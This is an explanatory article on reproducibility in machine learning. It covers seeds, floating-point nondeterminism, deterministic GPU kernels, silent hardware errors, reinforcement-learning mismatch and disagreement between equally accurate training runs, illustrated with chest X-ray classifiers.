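# Reproducibility of machine-learning systems, and why retraining or online learning changes their behaviour

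## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than hand-written rules. To build one that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, engineers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers on example images agree with the images' labels. Reproducibility is the ability to get the same thing again from such a system, but people disagree about whether that means the same finished model, the same answer for the same patient, or the same finding from a repeated experiment. Scientists want it so that they can confirm one another's results. Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators want it because they test a system at one point and then rely on that test for months or years, during which somebody will probably retrain the system, update it or move it to new hardware.

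One small experiment contains most of the parts. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, rebuilt CheXNet, a neural network that estimates from a chest X-ray the probability of each of 14 findings, pneumonia among them. The numbers inside the network are its weights, and together with the network's fixed design they determine its output for any image. Training sets the weights in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of images, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, and computes for every weight a gradient, the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. It then moves the weight a little the other way:

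new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01, one update changes a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 to 0.48. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, from starting weights to finished weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

Training is partly random because programs usually shuffle the training images and often draw the starting weights at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same seed gives the same shuffle. Zech and colleagues trained their network 50 times on the same 78,468 images with the same settings, changing only the seed. Every run began from the weights of a network already trained on ordinary photographs, so the seed affected only the order of the X-rays. Order alone is enough to change the result because each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose batch A moves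 a weight halfway towards 0 and batch B moves it halfway towards 1. If the weight starts at 0, A followed by B gives 0.5, while B followed by A gives 0.25.

### Four senses of the word

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveyed the definitions of reproducibility in use and found no agreement among them. The ACM, the largest society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other sciences, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) recounts. Anyone who has to keep track of a system's behaviour needs to distinguish four meanings, whatever they are called.

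The strictest standard is bitwise reproducibility, which means that repeating a training run gives exactly the same weights, bit for bit. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a "reproducible build" lets any outsider produce an identical program file from the published source code, which proves that nobody added anything during the build. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes the same practice for AI models. Checking a model this way requires a second training run, after which a computer can compare the two files in moments.

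Under a much looser standard, two runs agree if they reach about the same average score, such as accuracy, over a whole test set. Research papers mostly report this kind of agreement.

Reproducing a system can also mean getting the same decisions on individual inputs. A system is behaviourally reproducible if it gives the same decisions, within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. Somebody can check a claim of reproducibility only if it includes both the tolerance and the inputs, as in "the same within two percentage points of estimated risk, on these 5,000 X-rays".

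The last kind of reproduction is an independent repetition that reaches the same scientific conclusion. Gundersen reserves the word "reproducibility" for this kind, in which other investigators follow the original documentation and draw the same conclusion. In his example, an experiment on image classifiers, the outcome is the label for each image, the analysis is a table of error rates, and the interpretation is the claim that such networks compete with human vision. A second team may get different labels and error rates, but Gundersen counts the experiment as reproduced if the team reaches the same interpretation.

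These senses differ because they serve different purposes. Gundersen sees little value for science in another person running the same code on the same hardware, since only the person has changed. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, add that such a repetition can reproduce an error along with the result. Both points are right about science. But a hospital that has lost a server and wants its old classifier back needs the exact weights it tested, faults included. Independent confirmation that classifiers of this type work would not help it.

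The most serious confusion is between the average score and the individual decision. The 50 X-ray classifiers show that runs with similar average scores can treat the same patient differently. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. For pneumonia, the AUC averaged 0.760 on the full test set of 22,433 images, and 48 of the 50 runs fell within a range 0.023 wide. By that measure the runs produced much the same classifier, but one patient's estimated risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all the test images, depending on the run. A hospital that sent the top tenth of scores for urgent reading would have prioritized this patient's X-ray under some runs and left it in the ordinary queue under others.

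Across all X-rays and findings, the gap between an image's highest and lowest rank averaged 43 percentage points. That figure overstates the effect of a single retraining, because it compares the extremes of 50 runs. It also measures ranks, which can change a lot when most of the probabilities are small and close together. Still, equally accurate classifiers can disagree about many patients. Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right may make the same 100 mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree on 200 patients.

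Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found the same gap in actual diagnoses. They trained groups of 50 medical-image classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Depending on the type of image and the network design, between 1.2% and 50% of the samples got different diagnoses from different models in the same group, although in the main experiments statistical tests could separate only two models from the best of their group. The tests also failed to separate one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers whose measured accuracies differed by up to 16%, so such a failure is weak evidence that models perform equally well. The problem is not universal. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, point out that simpler methods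 such as logistic regression tend to have a single best solution for a given dataset, which a standard solver will find each time. The variation between runs therefore has to be measured for each system.

### Why the order of addition matters

Fixing the seed removes the random choices, but the arithmetic itself can still produce different bits from one run to the next.

Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form: a limited count of significant digits, multiplied by a power that sets the scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay on language models, explains the consequence with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format has room only for 1250, and the rest disappears. Every addition of a large number and a small one can lose something like this, and what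 it loses depends on what the program has already added up. In the format that most programming languages use by default:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Near that size, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and the subtraction gives zero. In the other grouping, the two large numbers cancel first and the result is 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that, unlike in exact arithmetic, the grouping can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

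Differences of that size are nearly always harmless in a single sum, but they can grow during training. The gradient for a batch combines contributions from many images, and a graphics processor splits such sums among many small processors working at once. If the partial results are added in a different order, a weight can change in its last digit. The program uses the changed weight to compute the next gradient, and over thousands of steps the two runs can drift apart until they differ as much as if they had used different seeds.

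Rounding does not create nondeterminism by itself, because adding the same numbers in the same order gives the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits each time. For results to differ, something else has to change the order, such as a different chip, a new version of a software library, or a program that adds partial results as they arrive. Hatta's list of what determines a trained model therefore goes beyond the seed to include the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software down to the compiler, and the hardware. Where exact identity cannot be achieved, Hatta proposes that developers declare a numerical tolerance and the statistical test used to certify it.

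### Four kinds of change

Systems also change because people modify them. Anyone relying on earlier tests needs to know which parts change and whether someone can examine the new version before it affects anyone.

| Kind of change | What differs from before | Moment for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Nothing by intention: same code, data, settings and seed | Yes, and the first test is a comparison with the old weights |
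| Retraining | New weights from a separate run, often with newer data or code | Yes, before release |
| Fine-tuning | Existing weights, moved by further training on a smaller dataset | Yes, before release |
| Online learning | The weights of the deployed model, as it meets data in use | Only if the operator holds updates back to create one |

If a re-run reproduces the weights bit for bit, they don't need to be tested again. Otherwise, the re-run has produced a new version and counts as retraining, even if no change was intended. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, but its effects are not guaranteed to be small. The 50 X-ray classifiers differed even though they were all fine-tuned from the same starting network.

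After retraining or fine-tuning, engineers can examine the new model while the old one stays in use. Online learning, in its simplest form, changes the model during use, so a medical device that learns from its morning patients uses an untested version of the model on its afternoon patients. ISO/TS 24971-2, guidance from the international standards body ISO on risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, also distinguishes models that require retraining after a period of use from models that learn continuously from patient data. Manufacturers can avoid using untested versions by freezing the model, so that its weights change only through a controlled release.

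### What a validation is evidence about

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of validation from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015, which defines it as confirmation, with objective evidence, that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Validation therefore applies only to a particular use. A validation of the X-ray classifier might support the claim that one set of weights misses no more than a certain share of collapsed lungs among adults at hospitals like those in the test. It would not support the same claim about children or other weights.

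How strong such evidence can be depends on the number of trials, and for rare failures the numbers become uncomfortable quickly. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound after a clean test, look for the failure rate at which so long a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

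(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and described it as suitable for n above 30. The exact formula gives nearly the same results. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 below 1 in 100, and 2,995 below 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

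That is more X-rays than Zech and colleagues had in their full test set. Only X-rays that show a collapsed lung count, because a classifier cannot miss one that isn't there. Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 collapsed lungs, and the classifier must detect all of them. A single miss raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

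A small test that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful output from an AI model. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 such prompts will pass the whole test about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate will pass about 77% of the time, so passing does little to distinguish them. Kaur still considers such tests useful for more common failures, since 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100.

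This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent how the system will be used. A clean test result cannot confirm either assumption. Ten X-rays of each of 3,000 patients are not 30,000 independent trials, and showing the same image 30,000 times to a program that always gives the same answer is only one trial. If the test images came from a single hospital's scanner, the bound holds for that scanner, but the test is much weaker evidence about a hospital with different machines or sicker patients.

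And p has to belong to one fixed version. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) trained eye-image classifiers with three seeds and found that accuracy varied between seeds by a standard deviation of less than 0.01. It then froze the models from one seed and used them for every test on outside data. That was sound practice, so the outside results are evidence about that seed's weights. The other two seeds gave similar averages, but as the X-ray classifiers show, models with similar averages can still make quite different mistakes.

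Pooling trials across versions does not solve this problem. If three versions each complete 10,000 trials without a failure, the results support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on their average failure rate, but only about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of any one version, and only one version reads a given patient's X-ray. Under online learning, if the weights change after every case, the 30,000 trials may be one trial each on 30,000 slightly different models, none of which will read the next X-ray.

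## Making a training run repeatable

An engineer who wants the same weights twice usually starts by fixing the random seed, because this takes only a line or two of code and removes the obvious randomness. The other sources of variation take more work to remove, and removing some of them slows training. All of them have to be removed, because leaving even one brings the new model hardly any closer to the old one. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, and the finished networks varied nearly as much as with all the other sources combined.

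### Random choices that a seed controls

The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random-number generator, which computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a seed. Programs usually reshuffle the data before each pass over it.

Augmentation and dropout also use random numbers throughout training, and a seed controls both. Augmentation alters each training image a little, for example by cropping or mirroring it, so that the network is rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them.

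It helps to give each source of randomness its own generator. If they share one, an extra draw shifts all the later ones, so adding a dropout layer would also reshuffle the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a setup with separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation. In that setup, changing only the data-order seed gives the network the same altered images in a different sequence, and fixing all three seeds produces the same network every time. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, instead used a single generator for each run and documented the order in which the program drew from it.

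Parallel data loading can make a training run unrepeatable even when the seed is fixed. Several worker processes often prepare batches at once, because one process cannot read and alter images fast enough to keep a graphics processor (GPU) busy. If the workers share a random-number generator, the next number goes to whichever worker draws first. Hatta makes the same point about distributed training, where the numbers a program draws depend on scheduling as well as on the seed. The remedy is to give each worker its own generator, seeded from the main seed and the worker's number, and to use the batches in a fixed order.

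The number of workers has to stay the same too. If four workers take turns, worker 1 prepares the fifth batch, but with eight workers, worker 5 prepares it and applies different random crops.

### Additions in arrival order

When several GPU cores have to add their results to the same number, the quickest method is atomic addition. The hardware guarantees that every result is added exactly once, but the cores add their results in whatever order they finish. A random seed does not control that order, so the rounding can differ from run to run.

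Thinking Machines Lab explains that most operations in a neural network can avoid this with almost no loss of speed. If a program has 500 sums to compute, it can give each core a whole sum. If it has only one sum of 100 numbers, it can split the numbers into five groups of 20 and add the five subtotals in a fixed order. The forward pass of a language model, which computes the outputs, normally contains no atomic additions. The main exception is the attention operation in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

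Attention combines information from different parts of a text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to use. During the backward pass, FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, assigns each core a block of keys and values. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, trace the nondeterminism to this division of work. A single core adds up the contributions from all the queries to a key block's gradient, so their order is fixed. A query's gradient needs contributions from every key block, and therefore from many cores, which by default add them atomically, in an order that can vary between runs.

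Qiang and colleagues measured this effect in isolation by running the same backward pass ten times. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00024 when every token could use every other, and 0.00049 when each token could use only earlier ones. Both figures were zero in FlashAttention's deterministic mode, in which the cores add one at a time in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (2026), which describes a more recent design for the same operation, reports that the ordinary nondeterministic versions produced bit-identical results from run to run on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

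Image classifiers can have the same problem. Summers and Dinneen found it in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, where repeating one operation changed its output by 0.003%. They could control every other source of variation they studied by setting a seed, but they could only switch this one on or off.

The same library can also introduce a less visible source of variation. It contains several algorithms for the same operation, and it can time them at the start of a run and keep the fastest. When two algorithms are about equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing decides which one is kept, and they may add numbers in different orders. Two runs can therefore differ even if each algorithm is repeatable. Turning off the timing test removes this variation, but sometimes results in a slower algorithm being used.

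### Devices and versions

Large models train on many GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU computes the gradient for its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add their results together. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped, which can change the rounded total even if each setup gives the same result every time. For example, in a format that rounds to three significant digits, one GPU adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1000, because each 4 is too small to change the total. Two GPUs that add two numbers each get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

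*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem when GPUs share a single matrix multiplication. Its method always adds numbers in a fixed tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, whichever GPU holds them. In the example, a single GPU would also compute (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) and get 1010. On large 16-bit multiplications, the method reaches only 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. Keeping the number and arrangement of GPUs the same usually takes less computing time.

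The step that combines results across GPUs also needs a fixed order, and whether it has one depends on the hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that additions inside NVIDIA's network switches are deterministic with Blackwell chips, and with the older Hopper chips if they run version 12.8 or later of NVIDIA's CUDA software.

According to Hatta's summary of the guidance for PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks, training can be repeatable on one platform and release. PyTorch gives no general guarantee across releases, across GPU designs, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor, so engineers have to keep the old software and the same type of chip available to repeat a run. Hatta also cites a method by Chen and colleagues that records a run's random numbers for replay and patches the nondeterministic operations. The method exactly reproduced six open-source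 models and one commercial model.

In PyTorch, the controls are as follows.

| Source of variation | Does a seed control it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, dropout | Yes | `torch.manual_seed` |
| Data order | Yes | A seeded generator for the data loader |
| Augmentation in parallel workers | Yes, one seed per worker | `worker_init_fn`, with a fixed number of workers |
| Additions in arrival order | No | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`; separately installed attention libraries need their own setting |
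| Automatic choice of algorithm | No | `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` |
| Number and arrangement of GPUs | No | Keep both the same |
| Library versions and type of chip | No | Keep both the same |
| Faulty chips | No | Repeat the calculation on another machine |

The setting for arrival-order additions also makes PyTorch stop with an error when it reaches an operation that is marked as nondeterministic and has no deterministic version. The engineer then knows which operation to replace.

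### Chips that give wrong answers

The last row of the table differs from the others because the arithmetic is wrong, not just rounded differently. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes hardware that returns incorrect results without warning the user. The usual cause is a hidden defect that causes errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The chance of encountering such a defect rises when thousands of chips run for weeks.

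Such errors are hard to recognize from the training curve. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that some corruption looks like harmless numerical noise, while some causes brief jumps in the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) or permanently changes the weights. In experiments with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they limited the damage by checking for suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest step whenever they found one. However, this method can miss corrupted updates that look harmless, and even those are enough to prevent a bitwise match.

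In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) protected the parts of training most vulnerable to errors. In the forward pass, errors in computing queries and keys caused lasting deviations, so they computed that part twice. In the backward pass, where an error occurred mattered less than the size of the gradients it affected. Their protection kept training close to a fault-free run and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. They injected artificial faults into models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so the result depends on how well those faults resemble real ones.

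Deterministic training can help detect faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared machines that a fleet-management system had flagged as unhealthy with healthy ones. Both ran the same training setup deterministically, so a difference in their results pointed to the hardware. Without determinism, ordinary rounding differences would have hidden the smaller errors.

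### What determinism costs

Summers and Dinneen reported that deterministic cuDNN operations reduced speed by about 15%, but that figure comes from one library and a small image classifier. *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, a 2021 comparison across networks and hardware, reported overheads of up to 746%, 241% and 196% on different GPU designs. With a 746% overhead, a run takes almost eight and a half times as long. The overhead varied widely with the network and the chip, so engineers have to measure it on their own systems.

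For large language models, the slowdown from making training deterministic comes mostly from the backward pass of attention. Qiang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, which means the operation took up to about 61% longer. *FoldAttention* reports that it took 24% longer in the same mode, and 19% longer for FlashAttention-4. The rest of the model adds little to the slowdown. Matrix multiplications, for example, lose their fixed order of addition only when several cores share one sum, which is usually unnecessary in large-batch training because there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy. If the backward pass of attention takes a fifth of each training step, making it 24% longer adds about 5% to the step.

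Part of this slowdown comes from poor scheduling. In FlashAttention-3, cores can sit idle while they wait to add to the same query's gradient. Qiang and colleagues start each core on a different block, so the cores reach each gradient at different times and don't have to wait. This made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast and a whole layer of the model about 5% faster on average. In one of the two attention types, however, it was slightly slower than the original schedule on the longest texts.

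*FoldAttention* avoids the queue by using a form of addition whose result does not depend on the order. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the time for a full training step was within 0.5% of that for the nondeterministic versions, so speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid determinism for this kind of model. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights, but each covered only about 32 million tokens, whereas large models train on trillions.

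### Reinforcement learning with two programs

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a checking program gives each one a reward, and the training step makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. Engineers usually run two programs, a generator that produces text quickly and a trainer that computes gradients. Both load the same weights, but they divide the work among GPUs differently and use different low-level code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer.

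The basic training formula leaves no room for such a difference. In its simplest form:

update = learning rate × average over generated answers of (reward × gradient of log p_train)

Here p_train is the probability that the trainer assigns to the answer. If an answer has a probability of 20% in the generator and 25% in the trainer, it will make up about 20 of every 100 generated answers, but the formula requires 25. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by p_train ÷ p_generate. In this example the weight is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25, so the 20 answers count as 25.

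Small differences can build up over a long answer, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% higher at each of 4,096 tokens, the weight for the whole answer would be 1.001⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 60. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but they can still add up to more in a longer answer.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect in September 2025 by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, with a sharp jump in the loss around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without it once the engineers had made the generator and the trainer match bit for bit.

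The engineers also tracked the KL divergence between the two programs, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. It stayed at zero in the bitwise run and around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in the weighted run. In the uncorrected run, it rose sharply at about the time the reward fell. That timing doesn't show whether the mismatch caused the collapse or the collapse caused the mismatch, and there was only one run of each type. But both remedies prevented the collapse, and they have little in common except that they deal with the mismatch, so the mismatch is the most likely cause.

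Zhang and colleagues later found a milder effect in a smaller model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems with the generator spread over four GPUs. With ordinary arithmetic, the trained model solved 60% of the problems on its first attempt. Making the generator batch-invariant, so that an answer does not depend on how many others it is processed with, raised this to 68%. Full bitwise agreement raised it to 73%.

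Bitwise agreement slowed text generation by between 22% and 63% compared with ordinary arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues list remedies with less overhead, including a 16-bit number format that keeps more digits and importance weighting with a cap on the weights. A team that only wants stable training can reasonably try these first. Exact agreement has the advantage of making mistakes obvious, because the KL divergence should be zero and any other value means that something is wrong.

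### Finding the first difference

Running the training twice and comparing the weights as it proceeds tests whether a training run is repeatable. Comparing full weight files would be slow for a large model, so the program computes a hash of the weights in each run and compares those instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data that, in practice, changes whenever even one bit of the data changes.

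1. Run the same training twice on the same machine for, say, 1,000 steps. Every 100 steps, save a checkpoint and record a hash of the weights. Also hash the optimizer's state (the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight) and the state of the random-number generators.
2. Find the first pair of hashes that differ. If the runs match at step 300 and differ at step 400, the first difference lies between them.
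3. Restart both runs from the checkpoint at step 300 and narrow the interval by bisection, comparing first at step 350, then at 325 or 375, and so on. Seven comparisons are enough to find one step among 100.
4. Within that step, compare the batch, the loss, the gradients on each GPU and the combined gradient, in that order.

Bisection works well when the difference appears at the same step each time. If values are added in the order they arrive, the difference may first appear at step 310 in one attempt and step 340 in the next, so it is safer to record a hash at every step of the restarted runs and find the first mismatch.

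The point where two runs first differ usually identifies the source. If the starting weights differ, the seed is not controlling them. If the batches differ, the cause is probably the shuffle, the augmentation or the loading workers. If the batches match but the loss does not, the likely causes are dropout and the choice of algorithm in the forward pass. If the loss matches but the gradients do not, that suggests an atomic addition in the backward pass. The engineer can confirm this by saving the inputs to one operation and running it ten times, as Qiang and colleagues did. If the gradients match on every GPU and only their sum differs, the cause is the step that combines them.

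The next test is to repeat the run on a second machine with the same chips and software. If each machine gives the same result every time but the two machines' results differ, some version or setting probably differs between them. If several machines give the same result and one gives a different result, that one may have a faulty chip.

A test with no mismatches covers only the steps it ran. By the rule of three, 1,000 matching steps are compatible with a mismatch in up to about 3 of every 1,000 steps, even if the steps are independent. The test should also include a deliberate stop and restart, because long runs on large clusters get interrupted. A program that saves the weights but not the state of its random-number generators will make different random choices after a restart than it would have made without the interruption.

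### When exact repetition is worth the price

Debugging is the strongest reason to make training bitwise reproducible. Bonin trained small language models on a single consumer graphics card with every random choice seeded, and some runs stalled early in training. The stalls were not tied to particular seeds, because rounding differences could decide whether a run stalled. Bonin repeated 20 launches with detailed measurements to catch four stalls, and none of 12 restarts from the same checkpoint stalled. With bitwise reproducibility, Bonin could have replayed a stalled run as often as necessary and added new measurements each time, as long as the measurements did not change the arithmetic.

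Auditing is another good reason to make training repeatable, since an outsider can then check a developer's account of how a model was made by repeating the training. Hatta accepts that few organizations could do this for a model with a trillion parameters, and suggests that auditors repeat only parts of the run. An auditor could start from the checkpoint at step 10,000, repeat 1,000 steps and compare the result with the developer's checkpoint at step 11,000. But if a developer had tampered with one of 100 such segments, a random audit of ten would miss it 90% of the time.

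Exact repetition is much less useful for finding out whether a training method works. Running the same seed twice gives the same model, so a researcher learns nothing about the models that other seeds would have produced. At an overhead of 15%, 100 deterministic runs take as much computing time as 115 ordinary ones, and at 746% they take as much as 846. A hospital also doesn't need a repeatable training run to recover a classifier it has already tested, because it can keep a copy of the weights, which requires only storage.

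## Measuring how far behaviour differs between training runs

Developers who retrain a model without repeating the old run exactly need to know how different the new model is likely to be. Average scores alone are not enough to estimate this, as the 50 X-ray classifiers showed, so developers also have to keep each run's outputs for individual inputs and compare them.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

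Summers and Dinneen tested how much each source of randomness contributes to differences between training runs. They gave each source its own seed, except cuDNN, which doesn't take one. To test a seeded source, they trained 100 models, each with a different seed for that source, and kept the other seeds fixed. They ran cuDNN in its deterministic mode except when testing it.

Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The network had 14 layers and classified about 90% of the test images correctly. For each group of 100 models, they calculated the standard deviation of the accuracy, which is roughly how far a typical run's accuracy is from the group's average. They also calculated the pairwise disagreement, which is the share of test images on which two models from the group give different answers,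 averaged over all pairs.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The source of variation made almost no difference. Varying all the sources together produced hardly more variation than varying one, and most of the differences in that column mean little because the standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02 points. The pattern was the same for a small language model, whose runs disagreed on about 17% of predictions whichever source Summers and Dinneen varied.

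Accuracy varies by only 0.25 points across these models, or 25 images out of 10,000, but two of them disagree on about 1,060 images. That is roughly halfway between the number they would disagree on if they made identical mistakes and the number if their mistakes never overlapped.

The disagreement is also close to the error rate, and there is a reason for that. Keller Jordan gives a short proof in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, a paper first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*. Take a set of photographs that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog", and suppose that 70% of them really do show cats. A run picked at random is then wrong with probability

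0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

and two runs picked at random disagree with exactly the same probability. The proof needs the share of runs that give an answer to match the share of images for which that answer is right. Real networks meet this condition only approximately. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Summers and Dinneen's networks had an error rate of about 28% but disagreed on only 20.7% of images. The error rate is still a useful first guess at the disagreement, because it takes only one training run to measure.

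### Why one bit is enough

The last row of the table comes from the smallest change a computer can make to a stored number, such as changing a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Summers and Dinneen trained one network normally and another with a single weight changed in this way. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks still differed. Across 100 runs with such changes, pairs of networks gave different predictions about as often as pairs with completely different starting weights.

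Summers and Dinneen call this sensitivity instability. A process is unstable if a tiny change at the start leads to a large change in the result. Two weights are enough to show how it can arise. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that training should make the output equal to the input. Any pair with a × b = 1 will do, including a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. If both weights start at the same value w, and the only training example is the number 1, each step changes them as follows:

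new w = w + learning rate × (1 − w²) × w

When w is close to zero, w² is negligible, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w about 10% further from zero at every step. A run that starts one billionth above zero ends at 1, and a run that starts one billionth below zero ends at −1. The two runs are indistinguishable at first, but the gap between them grows by about 10% per step and reaches its maximum after a little over 200 steps. In this tiny network, both final weights give the same outputs. A large network also has many sets of weights that fit its training data, but they give different answers to some new images.

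Small differences between training runs don't grow in linear models, such as logistic regression, because these models have only one layer of weights and their error forms a single bowl, with no ridge to separate the runs. If a weight has to reach 1 and each step takes it a tenth of the remaining distance, the gap between two runs shrinks by 10% per step. Summers and Dinneen trained linear classifiers with one-bit changes, and the classifiers gave the same answer to every test image. Adding a single hidden layer between input and output brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.14 or 0.28 percentage points, depending on the type of layer.

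Keeping the start of training identical does little to reduce variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes over the data and then let them differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. The length of training matters more. Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered network classified 5.14% of test images differently from the original, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the figures were 7.0% to 7.5% for the small change and about 8.5% for different seeds. So the sources of randomness produce similar amounts of variation only when training lasts long enough for small differences to finish growing.

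Averaging the outputs of several networks makes the result more stable, because the differences between the networks partly cancel. On Summers and Dinneen's test images, two averages of five networks disagreed 4.1% of the time, and two averages of 20 networks disagreed 2.0% of the time. Training that many networks takes a lot of computation. A method that takes less is to average five snapshots from one training run, over flipped and cropped copies of each image. This reduced the disagreement from 10.7% to 4.6% without any extra training, but it requires running the network many times for each prediction.

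### Many models that fit the test equally well

All of these measurements used test images similar to the training images. A deployed system also receives inputs that its test did not cover, and the runs can differ much more on those. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Neither training nor testing distinguishes between these models, so an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which one the developer gets.

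D'Amour and colleagues give an example with only two unknowns. A standard model of epidemics uses a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.2 per day with D = 10 days gives growth of about 10% a day, as does a β of 0.6 with D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak if D is 10 days, and only about 1.5% if it is 2. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting value of D.

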